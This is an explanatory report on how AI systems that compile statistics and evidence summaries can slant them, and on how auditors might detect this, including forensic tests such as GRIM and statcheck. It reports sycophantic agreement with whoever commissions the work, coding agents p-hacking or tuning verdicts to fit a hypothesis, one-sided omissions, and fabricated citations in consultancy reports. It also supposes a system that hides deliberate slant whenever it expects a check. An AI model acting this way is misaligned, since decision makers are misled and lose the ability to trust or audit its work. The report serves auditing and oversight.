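# Detecting systematic slant in AI-compiled statistics and evidence summaries

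## What slant is and how it enters evidence compiled by AI

Ministries, councils and companies increasingly act on statistics and evidence summaries compiled by AI. British civil servants used Redbox, an in-house assistant, for research and for summarizing documents until commercial products replaced it. In summer 2025 it had over 6,000 users and 30,000 messages a week, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*. This report calls any AI that gathers, cleans, analyses and summarizes evidence a *compiling system*. The decision maker receives an *evidence pack*, which contains figures, tables, a summary and the cited sources. The *working record* is the log of the searches, exclusions, code, prompts and discarded analyses behind the pack.

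*Slant* is a consistent tendency for errors, omissions or choices to favour one conclusion. If ten small choices in an evidence pack all favour closing a hospital, the pack may be slanted, even if nobody could call any single choice wrong. A pack with mistakes scattered in both directions is sloppy rather than slanted.

Statisticians typically separate systematic error from random error by splitting the expected squared error of an estimate into squared bias, variance and irreducible noise. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) applies this kind of split to a single fixed model that repeats the same task with varied prompts and fresh random sampling. Bias is how far the typical answer lies from the truth, and variance is how widely the answers spread. Averaging a hundred independent runs cuts the variance to a hundredth but does not change the bias. Slant is narrower than bias, because a system that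 overstates every figure by 5%, costs and benefits alike, is biased but may still favour neither side.

Slant also differs from fabrication. Anyone who looks up an invented study can show that it is false, but a slanted evidence pack may contain only true statements. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) draw this distinction for sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with the user, which changes the examples a person sees rather than adding falsehoods as hallucinations do. They also model a perfectly rational reader who names a hypothesis and receives examples drawn as if that hypothesis were true. If the reader treats these as ordinary evidence and updates by Bayes' rule, confidence in the hypothesis grows with every example. Yet readers as a group learn nothing, because belief averaged over the hypotheses they might have named is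 the same after the exchange as before it.

In one experiment, 557 people tried to work out the rule behind a set of number triples, which was that all three numbers had to be even. Among people who saw random even triples, 29.5% found the rule. When a chatbot was instructed to pick triples that fitted both the rule and the person's own guess, 8.4% found it, although those triples were genuine examples. With an unmodified GPT-5.1, 5.9% found it.

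A one-sided evidence summary can also be right. In The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science’s Most Trusted Tool*, a reporter describes asking Elicit, an AI tool that searches and summarizes research, whether vaccines cause autism. However the reporter phrased the question, Elicit answered that studies had consistently found no association. A summary that gave both sides equal weight would have been slanted. Slant should therefore be judged against what the evidence supports, though it is disputed who should decide that when informed people disagree.

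### One question, four stages

In this invented example, a regional government has piloted a wage subsidy for firms that hire the long-term unemployed and wants to know whether to keep it. The subsidy pays for itself if it raises the share of participants in work a year later by at least 4 percentage points. Ten studies of similar schemes exist, and the plain average of their estimates is 5.0 points.

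**Gathering.** The compiling system searches only what it can read. Two of the ten studies are behind a paywall, and their effects happen to average 6.6 points, while the other eight average 4.6. Leaving out inaccessible studies is common and hardly misconduct. Margaret Foster, who directs evidence synthesis services at a Texas A&M University library, told The New Republic that AI "gives you false sense that everything has been searched". According to the same article, small changes in the wording of a question can produce dramatically different results.

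**Cleaning.** In each of the eight studies, researchers lost contact with a tenth of each group before the year ended. The system counts all of these people as out of work, a cautious convention. This shrinks every effect by a tenth and lowers the average effect to 4.1.

**Analysis.** Two large studies include half of all the participants and found effects near 2.5 points, while the six small ones average 4.7. Weighting by size, which gives 3.6, is a standard choice, but so is counting the studies equally because each tested the idea in a different labour market. A complete set of such choices (outcome, sample, controls, model and method of inference) is a *specification*. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) points out that methodological reviewers check whether the reported analysis is valid given its specification, but often cannot tell whether someone picked that specification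 from many because of its result. AI agents make the problem worse because they can easily run a great many analyses.

**Summary.** The 95% interval around 3.6 runs from 2.0 to 5.2. The system correctly writes that the evidence does not establish that the subsidy covers its cost, but it omits that the interval is also consistent with a subsidy that more than pays for itself.

The estimate has fallen from 5.0 to 3.6, which is below the break-even line, so the minister's briefing pack now makes a case for stopping. No step contained a mistake, but the opposite choice at each stage would have kept the estimate at 5.0 and produced a pack that was just as easy to defend.

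### False alarms and missed slants

All four choices went against the subsidy, which may indicate slant but can also happen by chance. If the choice at each stage were a coin toss between two defensible options, all four would go against the subsidy in one pack out of 16. An auditor who flagged every such pack would therefore wrongly flag about 6% of even-handed packs. These errors are called *false positives*.

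*Statistical power* is the share of slanted cases that a check catches. If a slanted system takes the unfavourable option 70% of the time, all four choices go that way in only 24% of its packs (0.7⁴). An auditor who flags only those packs misses the other 76%.

More material helps a good deal. If we check ten packs from the same system, forty choices in all, and flag the system when 26 or more are unfavourable, we will flag an even-handed system about 4% of the time and the 70% system about 81% of the time. This assumes that the choices are independent, which is optimistic because a single habit may determine several of them.

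The reliability of a positive result also depends on how rare slant is. If 50 systems in 1,000 are slanted, the forty-choice test flags about 40 of them and about 38 of the other 950, so only about half of the flagged systems are slanted. An auditor needs to know the test's false positive rate to interpret a positive result, and its power to interpret a negative one.

### Why choices might keep falling the same way

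One source of slant is the *defaults learned in training*, the beliefs a model has before it sees any data. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, gave four AI agents synthetic datasets with identical numbers and changed only the labels. In the medical task, 20,000 patient records labelled the exposure as alcohol, COVID-19 vaccination or an unnamed "exposure X", and the agent had to decide whether it caused cancer of the pharynx. The data contained a real harmful effect, with an odds ratio of about 1.8 to 1.9. Also adjusting for medical visits and medication after the exposure would shrink the estimated effect, and in some analyses eliminate it.

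Across 1,800 runs of this task and two others, on election fraud and on the odds of a military attack succeeding, the agents answered yes most often when the label matched their prior beliefs and least often when it conflicted with them. Yang does not call this a defect in every case, because an analyst with sound prior knowledge may reach a better answer by using it. But the client never supplied the belief, may not expect it, and cannot see it in the decision record. Some agents also seemed to search harder or switch methods when the data contradicted their beliefs, but the evidence for that is weaker and comes mostly from the medical task.

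Slant can also come from the *wishes of whoever commissions the work*. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group in Germany and Switzerland, had a chatbot draft replies to two emails about AI regulation. One came from the office of a Social Democrat who worried about market concentration, the other from the office of the Christian Democrat Friedrich Merz, who worried about compliance costs. Both emails asked what the evidence most strongly supported. The chatbot wrote in the first reply that the evidence better supported strong regulation, and in the second that it better supported caution against sweeping regulation. It stated medium confidence in both.

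This was a small test, and similar swaps elsewhere had no such effect. But the same hazard applies to data work. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) warns that a researcher's stated prior, or a request for supportive evidence, may shape an agent's output in place of the data. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) is more reassuring. It found that although the model's language was measurably sycophantic, talking to it on average made people's choices converge, and made them more accurate where a right answer existed. Because the experiment tested people deciding after their own conversation with a chatbot, it is less reassuring about a briefing that a minister reads after someone else has written the prompt.

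*Contaminated sources* can slant an evidence summary even if the system compiling it is unbiased. The New Republic reports that the Trump administration has been removing datasets and studies from national libraries. A tool that searches what remains will miss the removed material. An interest group could also skew the available evidence by publishing a great deal. A second AI system that reads the same sources would probably confirm the first one's answer.

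The last origin is a *deliberate aim*. A builder might train or instruct a system to favour a product, a party or the builder's own interests, or the system might have acquired an aim of its own that a particular conclusion would serve. Deliberate slant is the hardest to catch because a builder or system can keep each step defensible and drop the slant whenever a check seems likely. Nobody has shown a deliberate aim in any of the public cases that follow.

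### The cases that have come to light

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations commissioned the consultancy Deloitte to review the system behind its rules for welfare recipients. In August 2025, a journalist passed on an academic's complaint that the report cited books and articles that did not exist. Letters the department later released show that Deloitte had used generative AI to complete citations and summarize a court case, and that it accepted the tools had probably contributed to the errors. The department asked for A$97,587.11 back. Deloitte corrected the references and the case summary and said its findings stood.

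The journalist also raised a subtler fault. The report had cited a real article, under the wrong title, to support design principles for the system, but the article argued against excessive conditions on welfare. Citing a real source that does not support the claim is much closer to slant than citing an invented one, and in this case the wrong title gave readers a reason to check the source.

A similar case emerged that November in Newfoundland and Labrador, where the Canadian province had paid Deloitte nearly C$1.6 million for a 526-page health staffing plan. The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* exposed the plan's false citations. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, reports that the plan's cost-effectiveness analyses drew on made-up papers. According to CTV News' *NL government pledges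 strict review on AI use*, one of these papers purported to compare recruiting health workers inside the province with recruiting them overseas. Deloitte stood by its recommendations and said it had used AI only to support a small number of citations.

South Africa also withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026, after the news outlet News24 found that several of the journals the draft cited were fictitious (ITWeb, *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted*, 2026). The minister who withdrew it called unverified AI-generated citations "the most plausible explanation" (SAnews, *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy*, 2026).

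A NZ$435,000 Deloitte report of November 2025 claimed that the city council in Wellington, New Zealand, had 330 surplus posts. It later emerged, according to Wong (2026) in *Mayor*, that the report had double-counted current employees with vacant roles, costed part-time staff at full-time salaries, treated any role with "project" in its title as a duplicate, and overstated staffing expenses by $21.5 million. Council papers put a more accurate surplus at 284, before correcting for other possible errors.

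Most of these errors seem to overstate the surplus or the wage bill, so Wellington comes closest of the four to slant. It is unclear how much of this AI caused. The mayor said that AI had written "large chunks" of the report but did not say which ones. Deloitte said that it uses AI tools where appropriate and was satisfied with the conclusions.

Each of these reports contained an error that an outsider could look up or a client could count. Anyone can search a library catalogue for an invented journal, and a council can check claims about its own staff. These checks would have found nothing if the reports had cited only real studies, chosen for their answers, and added up every column correctly. The public record is therefore very limited evidence of how common slant is, since it consists of reports with more visible errors. AlgorithmWatch similarly criticizes official guidance for having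 staff check AI output for accuracy, which misses what it calls "accurate-but-skewed outputs".

### Where auditors might look

Proposals for detecting slant differ over where an auditor should look. The approach that takes the least effort is to apply *forensic tests*, statistical checks on the reported figures that need no access to the underlying data. A related approach counts which way errors and choices fall across many packs instead of judging a single one. Some hold that an auditor has to do a *replication audit*, which means repeating the work, or a random part of it, and comparing the outcome with what was reported. Others would run the defensible specifications that the compiling system could have reported and see where its result falls among them. Two more proposals use AI. Several systems can check the same pack, or auditors can use adversarial tests, in which one system argues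 against another or a system is given cases designed to expose slant.

The argument between these views depends largely on two disputes. The first is about what counts as neutral, since an auditor can measure slant only against a neutral baseline. The second is about whether the evidence pack is enough for an audit, or whether auditors must also see the working record and be able to run the compiling system themselves.

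## Slants measured so far in AI summaries and analyses

Errors that anyone could look up exposed the problems in the consultancy reports. Slant is easier to see in experiments and audits, where researchers can compare what an AI system was given with what it produced. Most of these studies cover election questions, news, debates and research papers rather than complete evidence packs, so applying their findings to systems that compile evidence takes some judgement.

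### Which sources get in

In July 2026 AlgorithmWatch sent Google nearly 4,500 queries about three German state elections and recorded the AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that Google shows with its search results. It used a research interface provided under the EU's Digital Services Act. *Informationsroulette bei den Landtagswahlen* (Reuter, 2026) reports that almost half of the links in the Overviews led to fewer than ten sources, and that YouTube, which Google owns, appeared disproportionately often. Questions about opinion polls never produced an Overview, while questions about parties and candidates did 40% to 50% of the time. The Overviews often described candidates' positions in positive rather than neutral wording.

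Clara Helming, who led the audit, thinks the results point to deliberate decisions by Google about when Overviews appear, how they are worded and what they cite. Google replied that its AI search features draw on a wide range of sources and that it designs them to be neutral and objective. Commenting on the audit in *KI und Demokratie*, Spielkamp and Helming (2026) wrote that some Overviews amount to a kind of voting recommendation.

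These findings show selective sourcing, but not slant towards a party. Describing every candidate kindly doesn't favour any of them. The YouTube links are more suspicious because they benefit the company that built the AI. But YouTube also hosts a lot of election material, and it would help to know how often it appears in ordinary search results for the same queries.

Source choice also depends heavily on which model searches. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) asked five models the same question about each of 35 US Senate races every day for the 18 days before the November 2026 election. Across more than 15,750 answers, most pairs of models shared less than 10% of their sources. About a quarter of GPT's citations went to government websites and almost a fifth to candidates' own campaign sites. Claude almost never cited either, and over half of its citations were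 to news. Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers but for candidates' positions in only 6%.

Miyazaki and Thompson measured which sources the models chose but not which party benefited. Still, when an institution picks a system to compile evidence, it probably also determines much of the evidence it will see, and it is unlikely to know this.

Other audits counted omissions and errors. States United, a US organization that works on elections, found that ChatGPT gave incomplete lists of candidates for nearly 90% of queries about governors' races. That would be slant if ChatGPT repeatedly left out the same kind of candidate, but we can't tell from the 90% figure whether it did. In May 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* reported on a test by Forum AI, which put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots. About 90% of the answers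 on elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and nearly 36% contained a factual error, so at least 54% failed without containing one. Because Forum AI's 90% figure combines three kinds of failure, we can't tell how many of those answers were slanted, or in which direction.

In *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) report political bias. They used bots and proxies to put about 4,360 queries to four search engines and two language models before the 2024 European Parliament and US presidential elections. The systems they tested are more than two years old.

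There is less evidence on content planted for AI systems to find. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* cites work by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, on fake news sites seeded from Moscow. Ten leading AI models repeated the Russian claims roughly a third of the time and cited the seeded sites as authorities. That rate presumably applies to prompts about the planted stories and would be much lower for ordinary questions. The claims were also false, so a fact-checker could have caught them. NewsGuard's figure does not measure how well planting accurate but one-sided reports would work.

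### Summaries that overstate or omit

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 AI summaries with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three ways a summary could broaden a conclusion: dropping the quantity, so that a result about some patients became a claim about "patients"; turning a past-tense result about one sample into a present-tense generalization; and turning a finding into a recommendation.

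Experts had also summarized 100 full articles for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest of medical research. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries as in the experts' (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so the share of summaries with a broad conclusion differed by a smaller factor. If 20% of the experts' summaries had drawn a broad conclusion, for instance, the figure for AI would be about 55%. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect.

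Peters and Chin-Yee found that asking ChatGPT-4o to avoid inaccuracies made its summaries of medical abstracts more likely to contain a broad conclusion. Of 100 abstracts, 20 contained one, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries after a plain request and 80 when asked to avoid inaccuracies. Results varied enormously between models. The odds of a broad conclusion were about 39 times as high in LLaMA 3.3 70B's summaries as in the original abstracts, while the Claude models showed no significant difference. Testing ended in March 2025, and newer models have since superseded all ten that were tested, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems.

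Overgeneralizing creates a slant when most of the findings point the same way. If nine out of ten studies report that a treatment helped their participants, a summary that broadens all ten findings will push the reader towards adopting it. Peters and Chin-Yee judged summaries against the original text and did not check whether the broader claims were true, though some may have been.

A summary can also be slanted by what it leaves out. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, produce 2,000 summaries of 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006 for *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*. Common automatic scores were of little use for judging the summaries. In a toy debate about buying doughnuts, a legitimate paraphrase scored 0.62 on a standard measure of similarity in meaning, lower than a summary that swapped two speakers'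 positions (0.72) and one that dropped a speaker (0.71).

The researchers therefore gave each summary to a separate model, which used only the summary to reconstruct what each speaker had said. They then compared each reconstruction with the original speech. *Recall* measures how much of the speech made it into the summary, so low recall indicates omission. *Precision* measures how much of what the summary attributes to a speaker is supported by the speech, so low precision indicates misstatement. Three human experts checked a sample of the reconstructions and judged 96% of them correct.

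Both Claude models represented speakers from left-of-centre parties more fully than others. The gap was mainly in recall, as the summaries left out more of what the other parties had said but did not misquote them much. Part of this contrast follows from the scoring, because a speaker left out altogether counted as completely omitted but perfectly accurate. That seems fair, since a summary cannot misquote someone it never mentions. A more serious concern is that the speeches may not have been equally easy to condense. The analysis allowed for when each person spoke, but it could not test whether the same speech would be summarised differently if it came from another party.

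Phi-4, a smaller model, showed a similar lean only after Cunningham and colleagues changed how it summarized debates. When it summarized a whole debate at once, it left out so many speakers from the middle of the debate that no difference between parties was detectable. When it summarized each speech first and then combined the results, coverage evened out and the advantage for left-of-centre parties appeared. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not fix the neglect of the middle. Because unreliable summaries can hide slant, an auditor who finds a system unreliable should test it again after the fault is fixed.

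AI news summaries can also underrepresent centrist content. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, gave 13 open models equal numbers of articles from left, centre and right-leaning publishers. Proportional summaries would have been one-third centrist, but the actual share ranged from 4.1% to 22.3%. The models did not all lean the same way. Gemma 3 27B produced 65.6% right-leaning content, while the smallest Qwen 2.5 model produced 54.1% left-leaning content.

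Using equal shares as the neutral standard is open to dispute. The inputs and summaries were also labelled differently, the inputs by ratings of their publishers and the summaries by a text classifier. If the classifier rarely labels anything centrist, some of the shortage of centrist content in the summaries may be an artefact. Running the classifier on the source articles as well would show how much. Prompts intended to make the summaries fairer also led them to mention fewer of the people and organizations in the articles.

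AI summaries often shift the framing of their sources, but much of this cancels out because the shifts go in opposite directions. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), four small or older models summarized 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews. On average, the summary's sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) differed from the original's in 21.86% of cases. GPT-3.5-turbo made 14.2% of the interviews more positive and 10.6% more negative, a net positive shift of 3.6 percentage points. For the reviews, its figures were 7.9% and 8.1%, almost no net shift.

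By contrast, Phi-3-mini made 23.8% of the reviews more negative and only 10.7% more positive, which looks like slant. GPT-3.5-turbo changed the sentiment of 16% of the reviews, but its changes look like ordinary noise. GPT-4o-mini labelled the sentiment throughout, so any consistent bias in its labels could produce or hide a net shift.

### Analysis under pressure from a client

The studies described so far asked for an ordinary answer or summary. Clients often want a particular result, and several experiments have tested what happens when they say so.

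*Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* (Asher, Malzahn and colleagues, 2026) reports on 640 sessions in which two AI coding agents analysed data from four published political science studies that had found little or no effect. *P-hacking* means trying analyses until one comes out statistically significant. *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) says that the agents' estimates stayed stable even when the prompt asked outright for significant results, and that the agents refused such requests as scientific misconduct. But when a prompt presented the search for such results as a way of reporting uncertainty, the agents systematically tried alternative specifications and produced inflated estimates, with more inflation where the research design left more choices open.

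This is awkward for auditors because reporting how much a result varies across specifications is normally good practice. A prompt asking for the upper end of the plausible range therefore looks legitimate in the working record, but the evidence pack is misleading if it presents that upper end as the finding.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, found a slant that barely affected the estimates. They had two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, using data that 73 human teams had already analysed. Each agent completed the whole study, from research design to written conclusion, 20 times under each prompt.

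One prompt told the agent that it was a social scientist who believed the hypothesis and supported tougher immigration laws. Claude Code and Codex both changed their methods, but each agent's average estimate went from -0.008 to -0.007 standard deviations. Estimates from human teams differed more, averaging -0.013 for teams with anti-immigration views and -0.001 for teams with neutral views. The number of runs that ended in a verdict for the hypothesis rose from two to five for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex, but these increases could easily be chance.

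A blunter prompt included instructions for the agents to try defensible alternatives and "select the results that most closely align" with the hypothesis. Claude Code then reached a supportive verdict in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2. Yet the share of its estimates that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%, with overlapping uncertainty ranges. Codex's supportive verdicts rose only from three to five.

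The finding that estimates barely moved covers every model fitted in a run, and Claude Code fitted an average of 53 per run under the neutral prompt. An agent could select the few models that best support its conclusion without changing the overall distribution of estimates. A client who received only those few would see estimates that had shifted considerably.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change in verdicts mainly to missing decision rules. A decision rule states in advance what would count as support, for example that at least four of six coefficients must be negative and significant. Claude Code included such a rule in 11 of 20 plans under the neutral prompt and in 8 under the blunt prompt. Only three runs loosened a criterion, one of them by counting a p-value of 0.10 as support.

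The reported counts suggest that missing rules are only part of the explanation. Under the blunt prompt, 12 plans had no rule and 18 runs ended in support, so at least 6 of the supportive runs did have a rule. Under the neutral prompt, no run with a rule ended in support. Use of the rules also fell sharply, from 10 conclusions that quoted one under the neutral prompt to 2 under the blunt prompt.

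Balani and Panda tested only interpretation, leaving the model no statistical work to do. In each run, a model received a ready-made summary of results and an instruction on how to read it. The summaries covered four sets of results: a real effect, a *confounded* result (an apparent effect that another variable explains), a large study with no effect, and a study too small to settle the matter. The instructions asked for a neutral reading, an honest reading, a search for every flaw, or a search for every sign of support. None asked for a false statement. Each of the 16 combinations ran 30 times, for a total of 480 runs.

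An AI judge with access to the correct interpretation then marked two things: whether the conclusion was wrong, and whether the tone was more positive or negative than it should have been. These were the worst combinations, with the neutral instruction for comparison:

| Results | Instruction | Wrong conclusion | Wrong conclusion under neutral instruction | Shifted tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study too small to tell | Find support | 100% | 3% | 97% |
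| Real effect | Find flaws | 97% | 0% | 100% |
| Study too small to tell | Find flaws | 70% | 3% | 100% |
| Study too small to tell | Be honest | 13% | 3% | 7% |
| Large study, no effect | Find flaws | 7% | 0% | 100% |
| Large study, no effect | Find support | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Confounded result | Find flaws | 0% | 0% | 83% |

Balani and Panda write that the first two combinations account for nearly all the wrong conclusions, but in their table the share is about two thirds (59 of 88), and most of the rest come from the third row. A sceptical client can apparently distort the model's conclusions as much as an enthusiastic one. The model called a real and consistent effect suspect, citing the sample size or how uniform the results were.

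Most of the errors in the top row went against what the client wanted. When asked to find support in a study too small to show whether there was an effect, the model usually declined to claim one, but then wrongly called the result a credible finding of no effect. An auditor who checked only for errors that favor the client would miss this.

In 120 attempts, no instruction led the model to a wrong conclusion about the confounded result. This is only limited reassurance, because the summary given to the model already marked the result as failing its robustness check. A system that compiles evidence from raw data has to identify the necessary check on its own.

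The judge is the weak point of this experiment. The paper names neither the judge nor the model that wrote the responses, and it reports no comparison with human ratings. The "tone-only" label was meant for responses whose conclusion was essentially right, but the judge applied it to all 30 responses in the second row, including 29 it had also marked as wrong, which makes the tone figures for such rows hard to interpret. Balani and Panda cite Hwang and colleagues, who found that some AI judges answered inconsistently up to 66% of the time when a question about the same content switched between positive and negative wording.

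A simple count of hedging words gives some independent support. For the real effect, responses averaged 9.6 hedging words under the instruction to find flaws, 4.6 under the neutral instruction and 2.0 under the instruction to find support. According to the paper, the instruction to find flaws produced the most hedging for every set of results, but for the study that was too small to be conclusive, the neutral instruction produced more (6.8 words against 5.4).

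These experiments used much stronger instructions than most officials would put in writing. They show that slant of this kind is possible and where it tends to appear, but not how often it happens in commissioned work. Alizadeh and colleagues' results also suggest that it depends on the agent. Judging by the totals, one prompt changed 16 of Claude Code's 20 verdicts but had little effect on Codex's.

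### Checking omissions and verdicts

An auditor who only recomputes the figures would approve much of this slanted work. Every regression behind a slanted conclusion can be correct, and recomputing figures doesn't reveal that a summary has left out a speaker.

To find omissions, an auditor needs a list of the evidence from a source other than the compiling system. In the wage subsidy example, a librarian could supply the list of ten studies. The auditor would see that the two studies missing from the pack had found larger effects than the rest. That difference matters more than the number of missing studies, because leaving out two typical studies would have made little difference to the pack. For written evidence, the auditor can compare how much of each side's case the summary keeps, as Cunningham and colleagues did for political parties.

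Someone should set the rule for a verdict before the results are in. The regional government could have decided to keep the subsidy if the whole 95% interval lay above the break-even line of 4 points, stop it if the whole interval lay below, and otherwise treat the question as open. The interval in the pack ran from 2.0 to 5.2, so the rule would have left the question open, and readers could have seen that the briefing's case for stopping departed from it. The auditor should apply the rule directly to the estimates, because Claude Code's plans show that a system can write down a sensible rule and then reach its verdict without using it.

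## The case for checking reported figures alone

An auditor often has only the evidence pack, with no independent list of the evidence and no decision rule to apply. Forensic tests suit this situation because figures computed from the same data constrain one another. Someone who has never seen the data can therefore sometimes prove that a figure is wrong.

The best argument for these tests is that asking for the data usually fails. *Recovering data from summary statistics*, by Heathers, Anaya and colleagues, lists several attempts to obtain the data behind published articles. One group of researchers received data from 38 of 141 authors, and another from 21 of 49. Even at a journal with a data-sharing policy, only 65 of 180 authors provided what the researchers asked for. Forensic tests need nobody's cooperation, and most take seconds on an ordinary computer, so an institution could check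 every pack it receives.

The tests have also exposed misconduct. John Carlisle, an anaesthetist, examined whether the patient groups in randomized trials differed at the outset by about as much as chance would produce. Heathers and colleagues call his 2012 analysis instrumental in confirming fraud by Yoshitaka Fujii, who by 2018 had more than 180 retracted papers, the most of any researcher. Reviewers of health research are now making such checks routine. Jung, Hussey and Elson report in *An overview of tools for detecting irregularities in reported summary statistics* that Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, will soon require a set of integrity checks called INSPECT-SR in all of them.

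### Averages that cannot exist

The simplest test is GRIM, short for granularity-related inconsistency of means. It applies to whole-number data, such as ratings from 1 to 5. Suppose an evidence pack reports that 28 trainees gave a course an average rating of 3.48. The ratings must add up to a whole number, but 3.48 × 28 is 97.44. The nearest possible totals, 97 and 98, give averages of 3.46 and 3.50, so no set of 28 ratings has an average of 3.48.

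The same reasoning works for percentages. A table cannot truthfully report that 41% of 28 trainees found work, because 11 trainees would be 39% and 12 would be 43%.

GRIM becomes less effective as samples grow. With 28 answers, only 28 of the 100 possible two-decimal endings can occur, so a mean that someone altered at random has a 72% chance of failing. With 90 answers, the chance is 10%. With 100 or more answers, every ending can occur, so the test finds nothing unless the pack reports a third decimal. This severely limits its use on official statistics, which often describe thousands of people, although tables broken down by town or age group may still contain small samples.

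In *The GRIM Test*, Brown and Heathers (2017) applied the test to 260 recent articles from leading psychology journals. Only 71 contained figures they could test. Of these, 36 had at least one apparently impossible mean, and 16 had several.

An impossible mean can have an innocent explanation. If one of the 28 trainees skipped the question, the mean could be 94/27, which rounds to 3.48. If each trainee answered two questions, it could be 195/56, which also rounds to 3.48. Motulsky notes in *Book Review* that Heathers, in his 2025 handbook of forensic tests, also says an inconsistency does not by itself prove misconduct. The inconsistency still gives the auditor a specific question to ask.

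GRIMMER extends the idea to standard deviations, which measure how widely the answers spread. Suppose the 28 ratings total 98, giving a mean of 3.50, and the pack reports a standard deviation of 1.22. The squares of the ratings would then have to total 383. A whole number and its square are either both odd or both even, so the total of the ratings and the total of their squares must also be both odd or both even. Since 98 is even and 383 is odd, a standard deviation of 1.22 is impossible. A standard deviation of 1.20 would need squares totalling 382, which passes this test because it is even.

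Jordan Anaya devised GRIMMER, and Allard later derived a simpler version. Allard credits the original with finding many impossible results in the work of Brian Wansink, a food researcher who had a string of papers retracted or corrected. A related check, TIDES, uses the limits of the scale. If 28 ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 average 4.8, most people must have answered 5, so the standard deviation cannot be much above 0.9.

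### Rebuilding the possible data

Figures can also be possible but very odd. SPRITE helps an auditor see this by constructing data sets that would produce the reported figures. It starts with a random set of answers that has the reported mean. It then repeatedly raises one answer and lowers another by the same amount, which changes the standard deviation but not the mean, until the standard deviation matches too. Unlike GRIM, it can handle samples in the thousands.

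Heathers and colleagues applied SPRITE to a study in which Wansink and his co-authors gave vegetables attractive names in school canteens. The 45 children in one group had supposedly taken an average of 19.4 carrots each, with a standard deviation of 19.9. Any data set that fits those figures must include at least one child who took 41 or more carrots. If the maximum was 41, nearly every child must have taken either none or 41.

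After critics complained, the researchers issued a correction that changed every mean in the table. They also explained that the carrots were matchsticks, each a quarter of a carrot, and that the children were aged 3 to 5 rather than 8 to 11. The journal later retracted the paper, citing a problem with how the paper attributed its funding. SPRITE had detected a real fault, but much of it was a misleading description.

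In another Wansink paper, the text contradicts a table. The text says that 77% of 401 men rated steak or beef as a comfort food at 4 or 5 out of 5, but the table gives an average rating of 3.2 for all the men. If 77% had answered at least 4, the average could not have been below 3.3, even if everyone else had answered 1. At least one of the figures was wrong. GRIM could not have detected this, because with 401 men any average reported to one decimal place is possible. An auditor should look for similar contradictions in AI evidence packs, where the system may write the summary and build the tables in separate steps.

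SPRITE samples the possible data sets and may miss some. CLOSURE lists all of them, so if it finds none, the reported figures cannot all be right. CLOSURE is slower, and on large problems SPRITE may be the only practical choice. *unsum* (Jung, 2026) provides a free implementation of CLOSURE. Its demonstration starts with 130 answers on a scale from 1 to 5, with a mean of 2.7 and a standard deviation of 1.9. There are 5,359 possible data sets that match these figures, and on average 88% of the answers in them are 1 or 5.

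This can expose a misleading summary as well as a false number. A system that described those 130 people as lukewarm would have reported the mean correctly, but hardly any of them could have held a middling opinion.

### Recomputing p-values

If a pack reports significance tests, the auditor can recompute each p-value from the test statistic and its degrees of freedom (roughly, the amount of independent data behind it). The free program statcheck automates this. It converts a document to plain text, searches for results in American Psychological Association format, recalculates each p-value and compares it with the reported one.

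Statcheck also allows for rounding. Suppose an article reports "*t*(28) = 2.0, *p* < .05". A *t* of exactly 2.0 gives a p-value of .055, but the reported 2.0 could have been rounded from any value between 1.95 and 2.05. The top of that range gives .0498, so statcheck accepts the result.

Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, ran the program on 258,105 results from 16,695 articles. Nearly half of the articles (49.6%) contained at least one p-value that did not match its test, and in 12.9% of the articles, a mismatch changed whether a result counted as significant.

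The errors also tended to favor significance. Of the results reported as significant, 1.56% were not significant on recalculation, while 0.97% of those reported as nonsignificant were significant. Nuijten and colleagues could not tell whether researchers had rounded p-values down, had double-checked only unwelcome results, or had made errors in both directions that journals then published selectively. The team could detect the slant only by counting the direction of errors across many results, which is a different method from testing each figure.

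In a comparison with a manual search, statcheck read only 67.5% of the results and skipped most of those in tables. In *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, Böschen (2024) ran it on 187 short test strings and found that it overlooked results with a semicolon in place of a comma or square brackets in place of round ones. It also misread many unfamiliar statistics as chi-square tests. Statcheck can flag correct p-values as inconsistent if the analyst adjusted them for multiple testing. Böschen concluded that nobody should use it to detect errors.

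That seems too harsh for journals that enforce the format, but it is a fair warning for evidence packs. Few journals outside psychology use the format, and ministerial briefings are even less likely to. The client could solve much of this problem by requiring the compiling system to list every test in a fixed format, which would take almost no extra work.

### Digits

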